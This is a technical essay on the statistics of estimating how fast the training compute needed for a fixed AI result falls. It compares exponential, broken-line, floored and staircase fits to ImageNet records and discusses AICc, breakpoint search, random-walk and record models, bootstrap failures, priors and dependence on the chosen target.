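The published estimates of 0.154 and 0.159 give a halving time of 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. To get the headline figure of nine months, Erdil and Besiroglu drew many new datasets at random from the original one, refitted the equation to each and averaged the halving times. The 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months comes from the same refits. The average is longer than 8.1 months because some much longer halving times skewed the results.

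In about 5% of the refits, the dataset constrained the parameters so weakly that an unrestricted fit gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added prior distributions, which pull the parameters towards zero unless the evidence clearly favours other values. They chose the strength of the pull by testing how well the equation predicted models left out of the fit.

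This approach avoids picking records, but it depends on an assumed relationship between compute and performance. Estimating how much compute a 2012 method would need to match a 2019 result requires extrapolating the older method's performance to a scale at which nobody trained it. If the assumed curve has the wrong shape, the error can end up in the year term and look like algorithmic progress. The curve also has a ceiling set by the data, which is one reason the halving time depends on the target score.

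Errors in the compute estimates now cause a different bias. Compute is an explanatory variable, and noise in an explanatory variable makes its effect look smaller than it is. Since compute budgets also grew over time, the year term includes some of the missing effect. Both changes shorten the estimated halving time. But teams with large budgets may also use better methods. The estimated effect of compute would then include some of the benefit of those methods, making the halving time look too long. The published results don't show which bias is larger.

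Ho and colleagues (2024) later applied a similar approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models and compared several forms of the equation by how well they predicted held-out data. They estimated that compute requirements halve about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Testing on held-out data guards against a badly fitting curve, but the estimated effect of compute still comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

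Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compare models within Llama families, which mostly separates the effect of good methods from that of large budgets, but the resulting rate depends heavily on which family they use.

Compute may not have a single, fixed effect on performance. Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones, so this effect changes as methods improve. To measure the change, researchers would have to train models with old and new methods at several sizes and compare the full curves of performance against compute. Hernandez and Brown recommended such curves in 2020 for cases in which reaching the target with an old method would be too expensive to test directly.

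## One steady exponential or a line with a break

Nearly every halving time so far was estimated by assuming that the compute requirement falls at a constant rate. If the rate changed partway through, the fitted halving time is an average over two periods and may describe neither of them. The ImageNet series looks uneven, with halving times of 13, 23, 3, 46 and 13 months between consecutive records.

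### Four curves for the same six records

A steady exponential is the simplest description. A broken-line fit has two straight segments on the logarithmic scale, joined at a breakpoint. A staircase stays level until someone invents a better method, then drops. The fourth possibility is a curve that flattens as it approaches a floor:

C(t) = F + (C₀ − F) · 2^(−t/H)

where F is an amount of compute that no method can go below. The next table shows what each curve gives when fitted to the six records. The squared error is the sum that least squares minimizes, with distances in halvings.

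| Curve | Parameters, including the noise | Squared error | Description of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 3 | 0.363 | Halving every 15.8 months |
| Exponential with a floor | 4 | 0.358 | Halving towards a floor of 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations |
| Broken line | 5 | 0.306 | Halving every 13.4 months until September 2014, then every 17.0 months |
| Staircase | At least one per record | 0 | Five separate drops |

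The best broken line bends somewhere between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and any date in those 27 months fits equally well. Only AlexNet lies before the bend, so the first segment can pass exactly through it, and the second is the line fitted to the other five records. This reduces the squared error by 16% compared with a single line. A break in April 2017, just before ShuffleNet followed MobileNet within eleven weeks, reduces it by only 0.1%. The two segments must meet at the break, so the line can't drop suddenly to match two records in quick succession.

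A staircase easily accounts for both the long gap and the cluster. If the four records between AlexNet and EfficientNet had come at random dates, the series would contain a gap of at least 31 months 74% of the time, and two successive models within eleven weeks of each other 48% of the time. Neither feature requires a change in the underlying pace. But a staircase with a free level for every record fits any series perfectly, and it gives no rate without an assumption about how often inventions occur and how much compute they save.

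The history of the methods also suggests that the savings came from separate inventions. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections with at least a 4.3-fold saving in compute, the size of the drop to GoogLeNet. They also cite a 14-fold saving from batch normalization when training a network to the accuracy of Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, it did not learn at all.

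However, the dates of inventions and records don't match. Batch normalization and residual connections, which let signals skip layers, date from 2015, in the middle of the 31 months without a record. They entered the series only in 2017, in small networks designed for phones. A step in the record therefore shows when somebody used an idea in a network that suited the target, which may be years after its invention.

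The data provide almost no evidence about a floor on training compute. The best-fitting floor, 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, is about a seventh of EfficientNet's compute, but it improves the fit by only 1%. A floor of 3 × 10¹⁵, half of EfficientNet's compute, raises the squared error by only about a tenth compared with no floor.

### Counting the parameters

A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, because the extra parameters can follow the noise. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, adds a penalty for this. For a least-squares fit with normal noise it is, up to a constant,

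AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of points, RSS is the squared error and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest value wins. A penalty of 2 per parameter is right for large samples but too small for short series, so the small-sample version adds a further term:

AICc = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

A straight line has three parameters: the starting level, the slope and the variance of the noise. A broken line with a free breakpoint adds a second slope and the date of the break, for a total of five. With six points, n − k − 1 is zero for the broken line, so the criterion is undefined. The next table shows how much a broken line must reduce the squared error to beat a single line in longer series.

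| Number of points | Required reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2,981-fold |
| 8 | 33-fold |
| 10 | 4.5-fold |
| 12 | 2.5-fold |
| 15 | 1.8-fold |
| 20 | 1.4-fold |

The criterion is defined for a curve with a floor, which has four parameters. With six points, that curve would have to reduce the squared error 148-fold to beat the steady exponential, but it reduces it by only 1%. The exponential wins mainly because six points are too few to support a more complicated curve. They are at least enough to rule out a flat line, meaning no progress, because the exponential reduces its squared error 55-fold and a 5.3-fold reduction would have been enough.

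Using all sixteen measured models gives more points. The best broken line then bends in May 2016, with a halving time of 39 months before the break and 8 months after it. Its squared error is lower than the single exponential's by a factor of 1.71, just over the required 1.65, so its AICc is lower by half a unit. A difference of Δ units corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(Δ/2), here only 1.3 to 1.

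Even a much stronger result would not show that progress sped up fivefold, because the sample shifts from large networks to small mobile ones at about the same time. AICc compares how well curves fit the points, so it can't show whether researchers changed how they chose the points. If anything, the records suggest a slight slowdown.

### Searching for the breakpoint

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the date of the break before looking at the data. Most analysts instead try every possible date and keep the one that fits best, which may be where the noise happens to look most like a bend. The same kind of selection makes compute records too low.

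Suppose a long series has evenly spaced points, normal noise and a perfectly straight trend. A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the breakpoint is fixed in advance. If the analyst can instead choose the breakpoint from the data, anywhere in the middle 80% of the period, the rate rises to about 20%. (This follows from a standard formula for how often a smooth random curve crosses a given level.) To bring the rate back to 5%, the change in slope must be about 2.6 standard errors instead of 2.0. AIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, so in a long series it would also select a broken line about a fifth of the time when the trend is straight.

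Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares a single line with a broken line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 models set a new high. Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints, and the best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken line, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the break.

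With AICc, the ratio in favor of the break drops from 13.5 to about 2.2. The broken line reduced the squared error about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the 1.56-fold reduction AICc requires to favor it with 17 points. If the breakpoint had been fixed in advance, chance would produce an improvement this large less than 1% of the time. Allowing for the search for the best breakpoint raises that to roughly 4%, assuming that errors are unrelated from one record to the next. The break is still more likely than not to reflect something real, but the evidence is much weaker than 13.5 to 1.

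Epoch AI also refitted both curves to 2,000 datasets drawn at random from the original, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them. The speedup ranged from 1.3- to 3.1-fold, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. These refits show how much the result depends on individual models. Because the original data already contain the bend, resampling them can't establish how often a straight trend would produce such a break.

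### A test on simulated accelerations

One can measure false alarms by simulating series with a known trend and running the whole search on each. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of 38 benchmarks. They generated model capabilities and benchmark difficulties, turned these into benchmark scores, and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. In a typical setup, 600 models appeared over ten years and each was tested on a quarter of the benchmarks.

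They then fitted a broken line with one estimated breakpoint to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of the slope within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The size of the acceleration had a much smaller effect on detection time.

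But the method also detected accelerations in series that had none. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. These false alarms occur partly because the method detects changes so early. After two or three months, only a handful of new models determine the second slope, so a rule that responds to them will also respond to noise.

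With a false-alarm rate this high, an alarm is weak evidence that progress has sped up. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that probability only to 23%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

On real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold.

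This series tracks capability, not the compute needed for a fixed result. Capability can rise faster because developers spend more on training, even if the halving time of the compute requirement stays the same. It can also rise because models use more compute when they answer questions, which is not counted as training compute.

Ho and colleagues also fitted lines directly to the models that set compute records within narrow bands of capability. The compute requirement fell between 2- and 400-fold a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10-fold. They accepted lines through as few as three models and considered the results quite unreliable. Estimates from short intervals are especially unreliable. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold reduction if extrapolated to a year.

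### Whether the 2024 break held

Later data support a faster capability trend, though not necessarily a sudden break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict later scores. It fits each curve to the early data, measures the curve's errors over the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a bend that only fits noise will usually make predictions worse.

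Three of the four measures showed acceleration: METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fit these three measures best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, including some without a break.

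The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a break would have been hard to detect. It may also better represent progress in other areas, since the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them.

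In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines again and found growth of 14 points a year for 13 record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year for 10 non-reasoning ones. No model set a new high between 9 June and mid-August. In mid-August the best score was two points below the reasoning line, equal to about seven weeks of growth, and still well within the 90% prediction band. The faster trend had therefore lasted for almost two years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026, which makes the comparison harder to extend.

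The two-line description also helps explain why the faster METR trend seems to have started before the first reasoning model was released. The essay *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start to February or March 2024, and OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Some models without step-by-step reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

A jump in September could explain at least part of this. On that month's release date, Epoch AI's reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A continuous broken line can't jump, so it has to steepen before September to reach the higher level by then. This means the fitted breakpoint can come months before the event that caused it.

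### Inventions that save more at larger scale

Experiments that compare old and new methods give better evidence about breaks than the shape of a short series. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of several sizes, using Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

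They then extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold came from dividing compute better between larger networks and more training text, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gain, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%. Most other changes saved less than twofold each.

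These findings support a staircase with a few large steps. Their main weakness is the extrapolation from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters to the far larger models of 2023. The result also depends on how well LSTMs would have performed at that scale with the best possible settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when they raised or lowered the difference in scaling by 25%.

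Innovations of this kind can also make a single step look like a smooth exponential. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of Transformers with a further improvement called mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. Measured against ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The comparison with LSTMs can therefore show steady progress even if nothing new is invented during the period.

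A fixed target avoids this problem. At AlexNet's accuracy, each invention saves a certain amount of compute once and appears as a single drop. But the size of the drop depends on the target, so the AlexNet halving time may not apply to harder targets. The experiments cover only language models, so they can't show which of the ImageNet gains depend on scale.

### The exponential as a summary

A halving time can still be useful if progress came in steps. An average of one halving every 15 or 16 months describes the total fall since AlexNet whether or not the path was smooth, just as a trip's average speed is correct even if the car stopped along the way.

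Averaging over many problems can also make progress smoother. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems, a type of optimization problem common in industry, on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute part of this regularity to the mix of easy and hard problems. An improvement that suddenly makes one problem easy changes the average only slightly. The AlexNet series has a single target, so its steps are not averaged out.

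The exponential becomes much riskier when used as a forecast. Hernandez and Brown don't predict whether their trend will continue, but they suggest that gains of only about twofold every five years would clearly indicate a slowdown. In the Atari series, Dorner saw progress stall in 2016 and then pick up quickly in 2017, after researchers began to predict the whole distribution of future rewards. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements by 2015 and needed a breakthrough to find more.

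Dorner also shows how quickly extrapolation becomes absurd, using Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from images. The number of samples needed for a score of 400 halved about every five months. If that continued, a system would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years. A single step of experience almost certainly can't teach a robot to walk, so the trend has to slow before then.

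The ImageNet line reaches a similar point later, in 2037, when it falls to the compute that ShuffleNet needs to train once on 1,000 photographs, one for each category in the benchmark. The choice of curve already matters for June 2026, when the steady exponential gives 0.15 × 10¹⁵ operations, the broken line gives 0.21 × 10¹⁵ and the curve with a floor gives 0.9 × 10¹⁵. The first and last estimates differ sixfold, although the two curves' squared errors on the six records differ by only 1%.

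## How wide the uncertainty is with six to fifteen points

The line fitted to the six ImageNet records gives a halving time of 15.8 months. The textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 19 months, but it assumes that the six measurements are independent and were not selected for being low.

### The textbook interval

The formula estimates the error in the slope from the scatter of the records around the line. Their squared error is 0.363. Fitting a level and a slope uses up two of the six points, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so the typical scatter is

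s = √(0.363/4) = 0.30 halvings

and the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)² = 0.30/√33.81 = 0.052 halvings a year.

In a large sample, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With only four degrees of freedom, the estimate of the scatter is rough, so the interval needs a larger multiplier from the t distribution, 2.78. The slope is therefore 0.760 ± 0.144, or between 0.617 and 0.904 halvings a year. Dividing 12 months by these limits gives halving times of 19.5 and 13.3 months.

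The interval is symmetric for the slope but not for the halving time, where it extends 2.5 months below the estimate and 3.7 months above it, because a given change in slope changes the halving time more when the slope is shallow. If the standard error were twice as large, the interval would run from 11.5 to 25.4 months, and if it were three times as large, from 10.1 to 36.5 months. At a little over five times, the interval for the slope would include zero and the halving time would have no upper limit.

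An analyst could instead calculate a standard error for the halving time and get a symmetric interval of 12.8 to 18.8 months. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that when an interval depends on the scale, analysts can choose the scale that gives the answer they want. The slope is the better choice here because, unlike the halving time, it is a weighted sum of the errors in log compute.

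### Why the textbook interval is too narrow

Selecting only record-setting models hides much of the scatter, because models chosen for their low compute requirements lie closer to a line than they otherwise would. Fitting all sixteen measured models gives a halving time of 13.7 months with a textbook interval of 9.8 to 22.8 months, which is twice as wide as the interval from the six records, despite the larger sample. The scatter around the line is 1.08 halvings for all sixteen models and 0.30 for the records. Part of the extra scatter comes from real differences between designs, so the wider interval is not simply the correct one.

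The formula also leaves out most of any error in AlexNet's figure. AlexNet has a leverage of 0.69, so an error in its figure shifts the fitted line at that point by 69% of the error and leaves only 31% as scatter. Because the whole series depends on this baseline, such an error can change the slope a lot while barely widening the interval.

Successive records are not independent either, though the usual models of records treat every attempt as a new random draw. ShuffleNet v2 is a revision of ShuffleNet v1, and new designs generally keep what worked in earlier ones. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in sport. Four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault, and about one in seven of the top 100 finishers in major marathons had also been in the top 100 the year before.

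### A random walk with drift

If improvements carry over from one model to the next, a random walk may describe the series better than a line with independent errors. In a random walk with drift, each value is the previous value plus an average change and a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − g + nₜ

Here g is the average fall per year, in halvings, and nₜ is the shock. In a random walk, an unusually efficient model permanently lowers the level from which later models start, whereas if models scatter around a fixed line, it has no effect on the next one.

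Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this random walk model for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes, the same number that six records give. They made over 6,000 forecasts of costs that were already known and compared the errors with those the model predicted. The random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a line with independent errors, especially over short periods.

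In this model, the best estimate of the rate depends only on the two end points, because all the changes in between add up to the total change. For the ImageNet series it is

g = 5.47 halvings / 6.99 years = 0.783 halvings a year,

or a halving time of 15.3 months. The four records in between affect only the estimate of the noise. Since the records are unevenly spaced, the variance of each shock should be proportional to the gap before it. If dᵢ is the fall over a gap of Δᵢ years, the yearly variance is

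K² = ¼ Σ (dᵢ − gΔᵢ)² / Δᵢ

| Gap between records | Years | Fall (halvings) | Expected fall (halvings) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GoogLeNet | 2.29 | 2.12 | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| GoogLeNet to MobileNet v1 | 2.58 | 1.36 | 2.02 | 0.17 |
| MobileNet v1 to ShuffleNet v1 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 2.53 |
| ShuffleNet v1 to ShuffleNet v2 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

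The sum is 3.04, so K is 0.87 halvings. The standard error of the rate is K/√6.99, or 0.33. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a margin of 0.92, so the rate is 0.78 ± 0.92 halvings a year. The fast end of the interval corresponds to a halving time of 7 months. The slow end is below zero, so the halving time has no finite upper limit.

The eleven weeks between MobileNet and ShuffleNet v1 contribute 83% of the sum. The formula divides by the length of the gap, so a large drop in a short time implies very strong shocks. Leaving out MobileNet doesn't change the estimated rate, but it narrows the interval to 10 to 32 months, even though there is one record fewer.

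A measurement error in MobileNet could have the same effect. If its measured compute is too high, the drop before it looks too small and the drop after it looks too large, which is the pattern in the table. The random walk model counts both deviations as real, permanent changes, so it probably overstates the noise when two records are close together.

This interval describes the uncertainty in the long-run rate behind the series, which matters for forecasts and for comparisons with other periods. It does not cast doubt on the 44-fold fall itself. The estimate of how fast the requirement fell between 2012 and 2019 is affected only by measurement errors at the two ends. If each end has a standard error of half a halving, the average halving time over those years was between 12 and 21 months.

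The range for forecasts is so wide that it is nearly useless. Farmer and Lafond's formula combines uncertainty in the rate with future shocks, and gives a forecast τ years ahead a variance of K²(τ + τ²/T), where T is the length of the series. From EfficientNet to June 2026, the forecast is 5.5 ± 9.1 halvings, which ranges from a 24,000-fold fall in required compute to a 12-fold rise.

Even this interval may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that the average squared error of their forecasts was about twice what it would have been if the shocks were independent, because cost changes tended to continue in the same direction the next year. If the ImageNet shocks were correlated to the same degree, the interval for the rate would be about 30% wider. But part of the correlation Farmer and Lafond found may come from their use of yearly average costs, and the ImageNet series doesn't use averages.

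### More records or more years

The benefit of additional records depends on which error model is right. The next table uses the rates and noise estimated above and varies only the number of records and the length of the series. The independent-error column assumes evenly spaced records.

| Records | Length of series | 95% interval, independent errors | 95% interval, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
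| 6 | 7 years | 13 to 19 months | 7 months to no limit |
| 10 | 7 years | 14 to 18 months | 8 months to over 40 years |
| 15 | 7 years | 14 to 18 months | 8 months to 14 years |
| 15 | 20 years | 15 to 16 months | 10 to 34 months |

Each new record helps average out the noise if the errors are independent. In a random walk, however, more records in the same seven years only improve the estimate of K, and even if K were known exactly, the halving time could be anywhere from 8 to 88 months. Narrowing that range much further requires data from more years. At the pace of the ImageNet series, fifteen records would take almost twenty years.

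### A series that can only fall

Neither error model is quite right for a running minimum. If the errors were independent, a very low measurement would usually be followed by a higher one, but in a record series it stays until another AI model beats it, so the error persists. A random walk allows errors to persist, but it also allows the record to rise, which a running minimum cannot do. With the values estimated above, it implies an 18% chance that the record will be higher after a year.

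*Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games* (2012) likewise distinguishes winning performances, which can get better or worse from one Games to the next, from world records, which always improve but come at random intervals.

Terpstra, in *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records*, models a record as a one-sided random walk. In each period the record has some chance of being broken, and if it is, the size of the improvement is a random positive number. Both the chance and the size can change over time. Terpstra estimates them by maximum likelihood, simulates ranges for future records, and applies the method to the men's 100 metres.

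A simple version for the ImageNet series assumes that records occur at random times with a constant average frequency. It also assumes that the drops follow an exponential distribution, in which small drops are common and large ones rare. The rate of progress is then the number of records per year times the average drop:

0.72 × 1.09 = 0.78 halvings a year

With five waits and five drops, the 95% interval extends a factor of 3.7 above and below the estimate, because the ratio of the estimated rate to the true one follows an F distribution with 10 and 10 degrees of freedom. The interval for the halving time is therefore 4 to 57 months. Unlike the ordinary random walk, this model always gives a finite upper limit on the halving time, because it allows only positive rates.

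The range is probably too wide, because the calculation treats the waits and the drops as unrelated. In the ImageNet series, the two largest drops came after the two longest waits, as expected if improvements accumulate before anyone measures them. The calculation also assumes a constant frequency. Berdahl and colleagues tested a consequence of this assumption on 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology, each with at least ten new records, and could rule out the assumption in about 35% of them.

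### The bootstrap with six points

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. An analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. Repeating the fit on thousands of such datasets shows how much the result varies.

With six records, any given one, such as AlexNet, is missing from about a third of the resampled datasets, since (5/6)⁶ is 0.33. Both AlexNet and EfficientNet are missing from 9%, so those refits cover less than four of the seven years. Hesterberg calls resampling whole observations "just plain dangerous" when the fit depends on a few unusual ones.

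The alternative is to keep the dates and resample only the distances from the fitted line. This keeps AlexNet in every dataset but gives intervals that are too narrow. The line was fitted to make those distances small, so the resampled scatter is only √(4/6), or 0.82, times as large as it should be. The usual percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refits, also lacks the t distribution's allowance for a small sample. For the ImageNet line, this interval would be about 14 to 18 months. Even if the errors were independent and normal, such an interval would contain the true rate only about 82% of the time instead of 95%.

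Resampling all sixteen models and picking out the records anew each time seems like a way to include the selection. It fails because a resampled dataset can't contain a measurement lower than the lowest original one. With n models, the resampled minimum is exactly equal to the original minimum with probability

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ

which is 64% for sixteen models. In the other 36% of datasets, EfficientNet is missing and the final record is higher. In reality, a repeat of the whole experiment could produce a final record on either side of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ operations.

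A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the probability only falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as n grows. In a paper on resampled medians, Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) note that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for several common statistics when extreme values are frequent or the data are otherwise irregular. *moonboot* (2024), which describes a resampling package, gives the maximum as an example of a statistic for which the ordinary bootstrap fails, and a minimum behaves the same way.

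The package's remedy is to draw fewer points than the dataset contains. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) cites conditions under which this works for a maximum. But the smaller samples must still be large enough to behave like the full dataset. If each sample had four draws from the sixteen ImageNet models, only 23% of samples would include EfficientNet, and four models are too few to show a trend in the records.

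The number of refits also matters. Hesterberg recommends at least 10,000 for routine use, while *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports 100 for its parameter estimates. If its interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time comes from the same 100, each end depends on the two or three most extreme refits on that side.

### What a prior contributes

The random walk's interval includes implausible rates, such as those at which the compute requirement rises over time. A prior distribution describes which rates are plausible before we look at the series. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the data under each rate gives the posterior distribution.

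Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a starting estimate that training compute requirements fall 3.5-fold per year. This is a halving time of 6.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. They measured how METR's time horizon increases with training compute within two families of language models, and attributed any growth in the time horizon that growth in compute did not explain to better algorithms.

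Language models may improve at a different rate from image classifiers, so the prior should be wider than that interval. A prior with the same center but twice the width on a logarithmic scale puts 95% of the probability on halving times between 1.2 and 36 months. Combining this prior with the random-walk estimate gives a halving time of about 14 months, with a 95% range of 8 to 36 months.

The ImageNet data moved the fast end of the range from 1.2 to 8 months, but the slow end still comes from the prior. A different prior could be based on older problems. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace of six areas, including chess and physics simulation, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years, that suggests a halving time of two to four years. Combined with the ImageNet data, a prior centered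 on two years, with the same width as before, gives a halving time of about 20 months and a range of 10 to 84 months. The change of prior moves the fast end by two months and the slow end by four years.

A prior can also help estimate the noise, which is hard to do from only five changes. Among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, costs that fell faster were also more erratic, and their fitted line predicts a K of 0.62 halvings for a technology that improves as fast as the ImageNet series. Transistors, memory chips and hard disks improved at similar rates and had K values between 0.35 and 0.55. If K were known to be 0.62 instead of the estimated 0.87, the random-walk interval would be 10 to 37 months. That interval may be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a statistically clear improvement, which removes series that are noisy relative to their trend.

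There is some direct evidence that borrowing information from other series helps. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 records in 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They predicted the size of each improvement either from one category alone or with a model that shares information among all 25.

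The shared model used only the first three records of each category and had an average error of 3.29%. The separate models had an error of 3.54%, almost the same as always predicting no improvement, even though they could also use each later record before predicting the next. When the shared model used the first ten records, the two errors were nearly equal, at 3.20% and 3.22%. Speedrunning categories resemble one another more than machine translation resembles image classification, so a shared model may help less with compute records.

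### The choice of target

All these intervals are for one target, AlexNet's accuracy, so they don't account for the possibility that the rate might differ for other targets. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time their statistical model implies for several levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
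| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving time at the hardest target is less than a tenth of that at the easiest. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that, in general, early methods can reach an easy target with enough extra compute, so the measured saving is modest. But those methods may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, and almost any later method then looks like a huge improvement.

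In their equation, this happens because the training data set a limit, S, on accuracy. Holding the target P and the amount of data fixed gives

H = ln 2 · α_compute / [α_year + β_year · (1 − S)/(1 − P/S)]

where α_year is the yearly improvement in the use of compute and β_year the yearly improvement in the use of data. As P gets close to S, the denominator of the last fraction approaches zero and the halving time shrinks towards zero.

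With the published estimates and ImageNet's own photographs, S was 87.0% in 2018. For that year, the formula gives 7.7, 7.5, 6.7 and 5.5 months for the first four targets, close to the values in the table. It gives no halving time for 88%, because that target is above the limit. The 0.67 months must therefore have been calculated with more data or a later date, and it comes from a part of the curve where small errors change the result greatly.

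The pattern depends on β_year, which is estimated at 0.019 with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.089. If β_year were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every target the data allow. If it were negative, harder targets would have longer halving times. The tenfold range is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Transformers saved more compute at a harder target, which is better evidence that the target matters. However, Hernandez and Brown's two ImageNet targets gave similar rates, though the harder one had only two models. A wider interval around the AlexNet rate would not solve this problem, because each target can have its own correct halving time.

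### What to report with a halving time

Someone who publishes a halving time from a few records can make these uncertainties visible in five steps.

1. Publish every measured model, including those that did not set a record, with its date, its compute and the origin of each figure. Say how long after the last record anyone kept looking for a better one.
2. Refit the line without each record in turn and give the range, which is 15.4 to 17.0 months for ImageNet. Label it as a check on single models, since it is not a confidence interval.
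3. Give the interval for both error models, in halvings per year as well as in months. For ImageNet, these are 0.62 to 0.90 with independent errors and −0.13 to 1.70 with a random walk. The yearly rates show how far an interval extends past zero, which "no upper limit" does not. If the analysis uses a prior, show the result for at least two.
4. Simulate the selection. Choose a true rate and an amount of measurement noise, generate measurements for all the models at their real dates, pick out the records and fit the line. Repeat this many times, and adjust the true rate until the average fitted slope matches the published one. Unlike the bootstrap, a simulation can produce values below the lowest real measurement. It can also include real differences between designs and rounding to whole epochs, which the bias formula for steady progress leaves out. Report the corrected rate for several noise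 levels unless repeated training runs have measured the noise.
5. Repeat the analysis for several targets chosen in advance, each with its own baseline and more than two records. List the halving times separately, because an average would hide any dependence on the target.
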